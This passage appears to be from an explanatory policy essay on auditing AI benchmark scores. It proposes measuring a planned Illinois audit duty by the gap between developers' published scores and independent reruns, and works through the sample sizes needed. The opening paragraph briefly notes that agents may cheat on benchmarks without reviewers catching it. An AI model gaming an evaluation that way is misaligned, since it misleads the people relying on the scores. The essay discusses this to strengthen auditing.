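Auditors should be more cautious about certifying that a score measures real ability. On open-ended work, an AI judge's mistakes can consistently favour one agent, and a reviewer who reports no cheating may have missed some. An audit report should separate the facts the auditor confirmed, such as the number of runs, from opinions about what the benchmark measures. If a law required a single pass or fail, companies would have a reason to advertise a pass as an endorsement of everything in the table.

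### How to tell whether a legal duty works

The Illinois audits haven't started, so nobody knows whether they will make scores more accurate. A good measure would be the gap between a developer's published score and the score an independent tester gets with the same model, harness and settings. A rise in the number of completed forms wouldn't show that accuracy had improved.

That gap might shrink for other reasons, such as better software, so researchers would need to compare audited scores with unaudited scores that the same companies publish on ordinary benchmarks. Suppose the average gap falls from 6 points to 3 for audited scores and from 6 to 5 for the others. The estimated effect of the audits is then a reduction of 3 − 1 = 2 points. A regulator could get stronger evidence by choosing at random which scores to audit, because any other differences between the two groups would then be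 due to chance.

Either study would need many reruns. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points and each of the four averages comes from 25 scores, the estimate has a standard error of 2 points, as large as the effect. Reducing it to 1 point would take 100 scores per average, or 400 in all. Reuel and colleagues' database has 180 cases with scores from both a developer and an outsider. Half of the 400 scores must predate the audits, so independent testers would need to collect them by the end of 2027.
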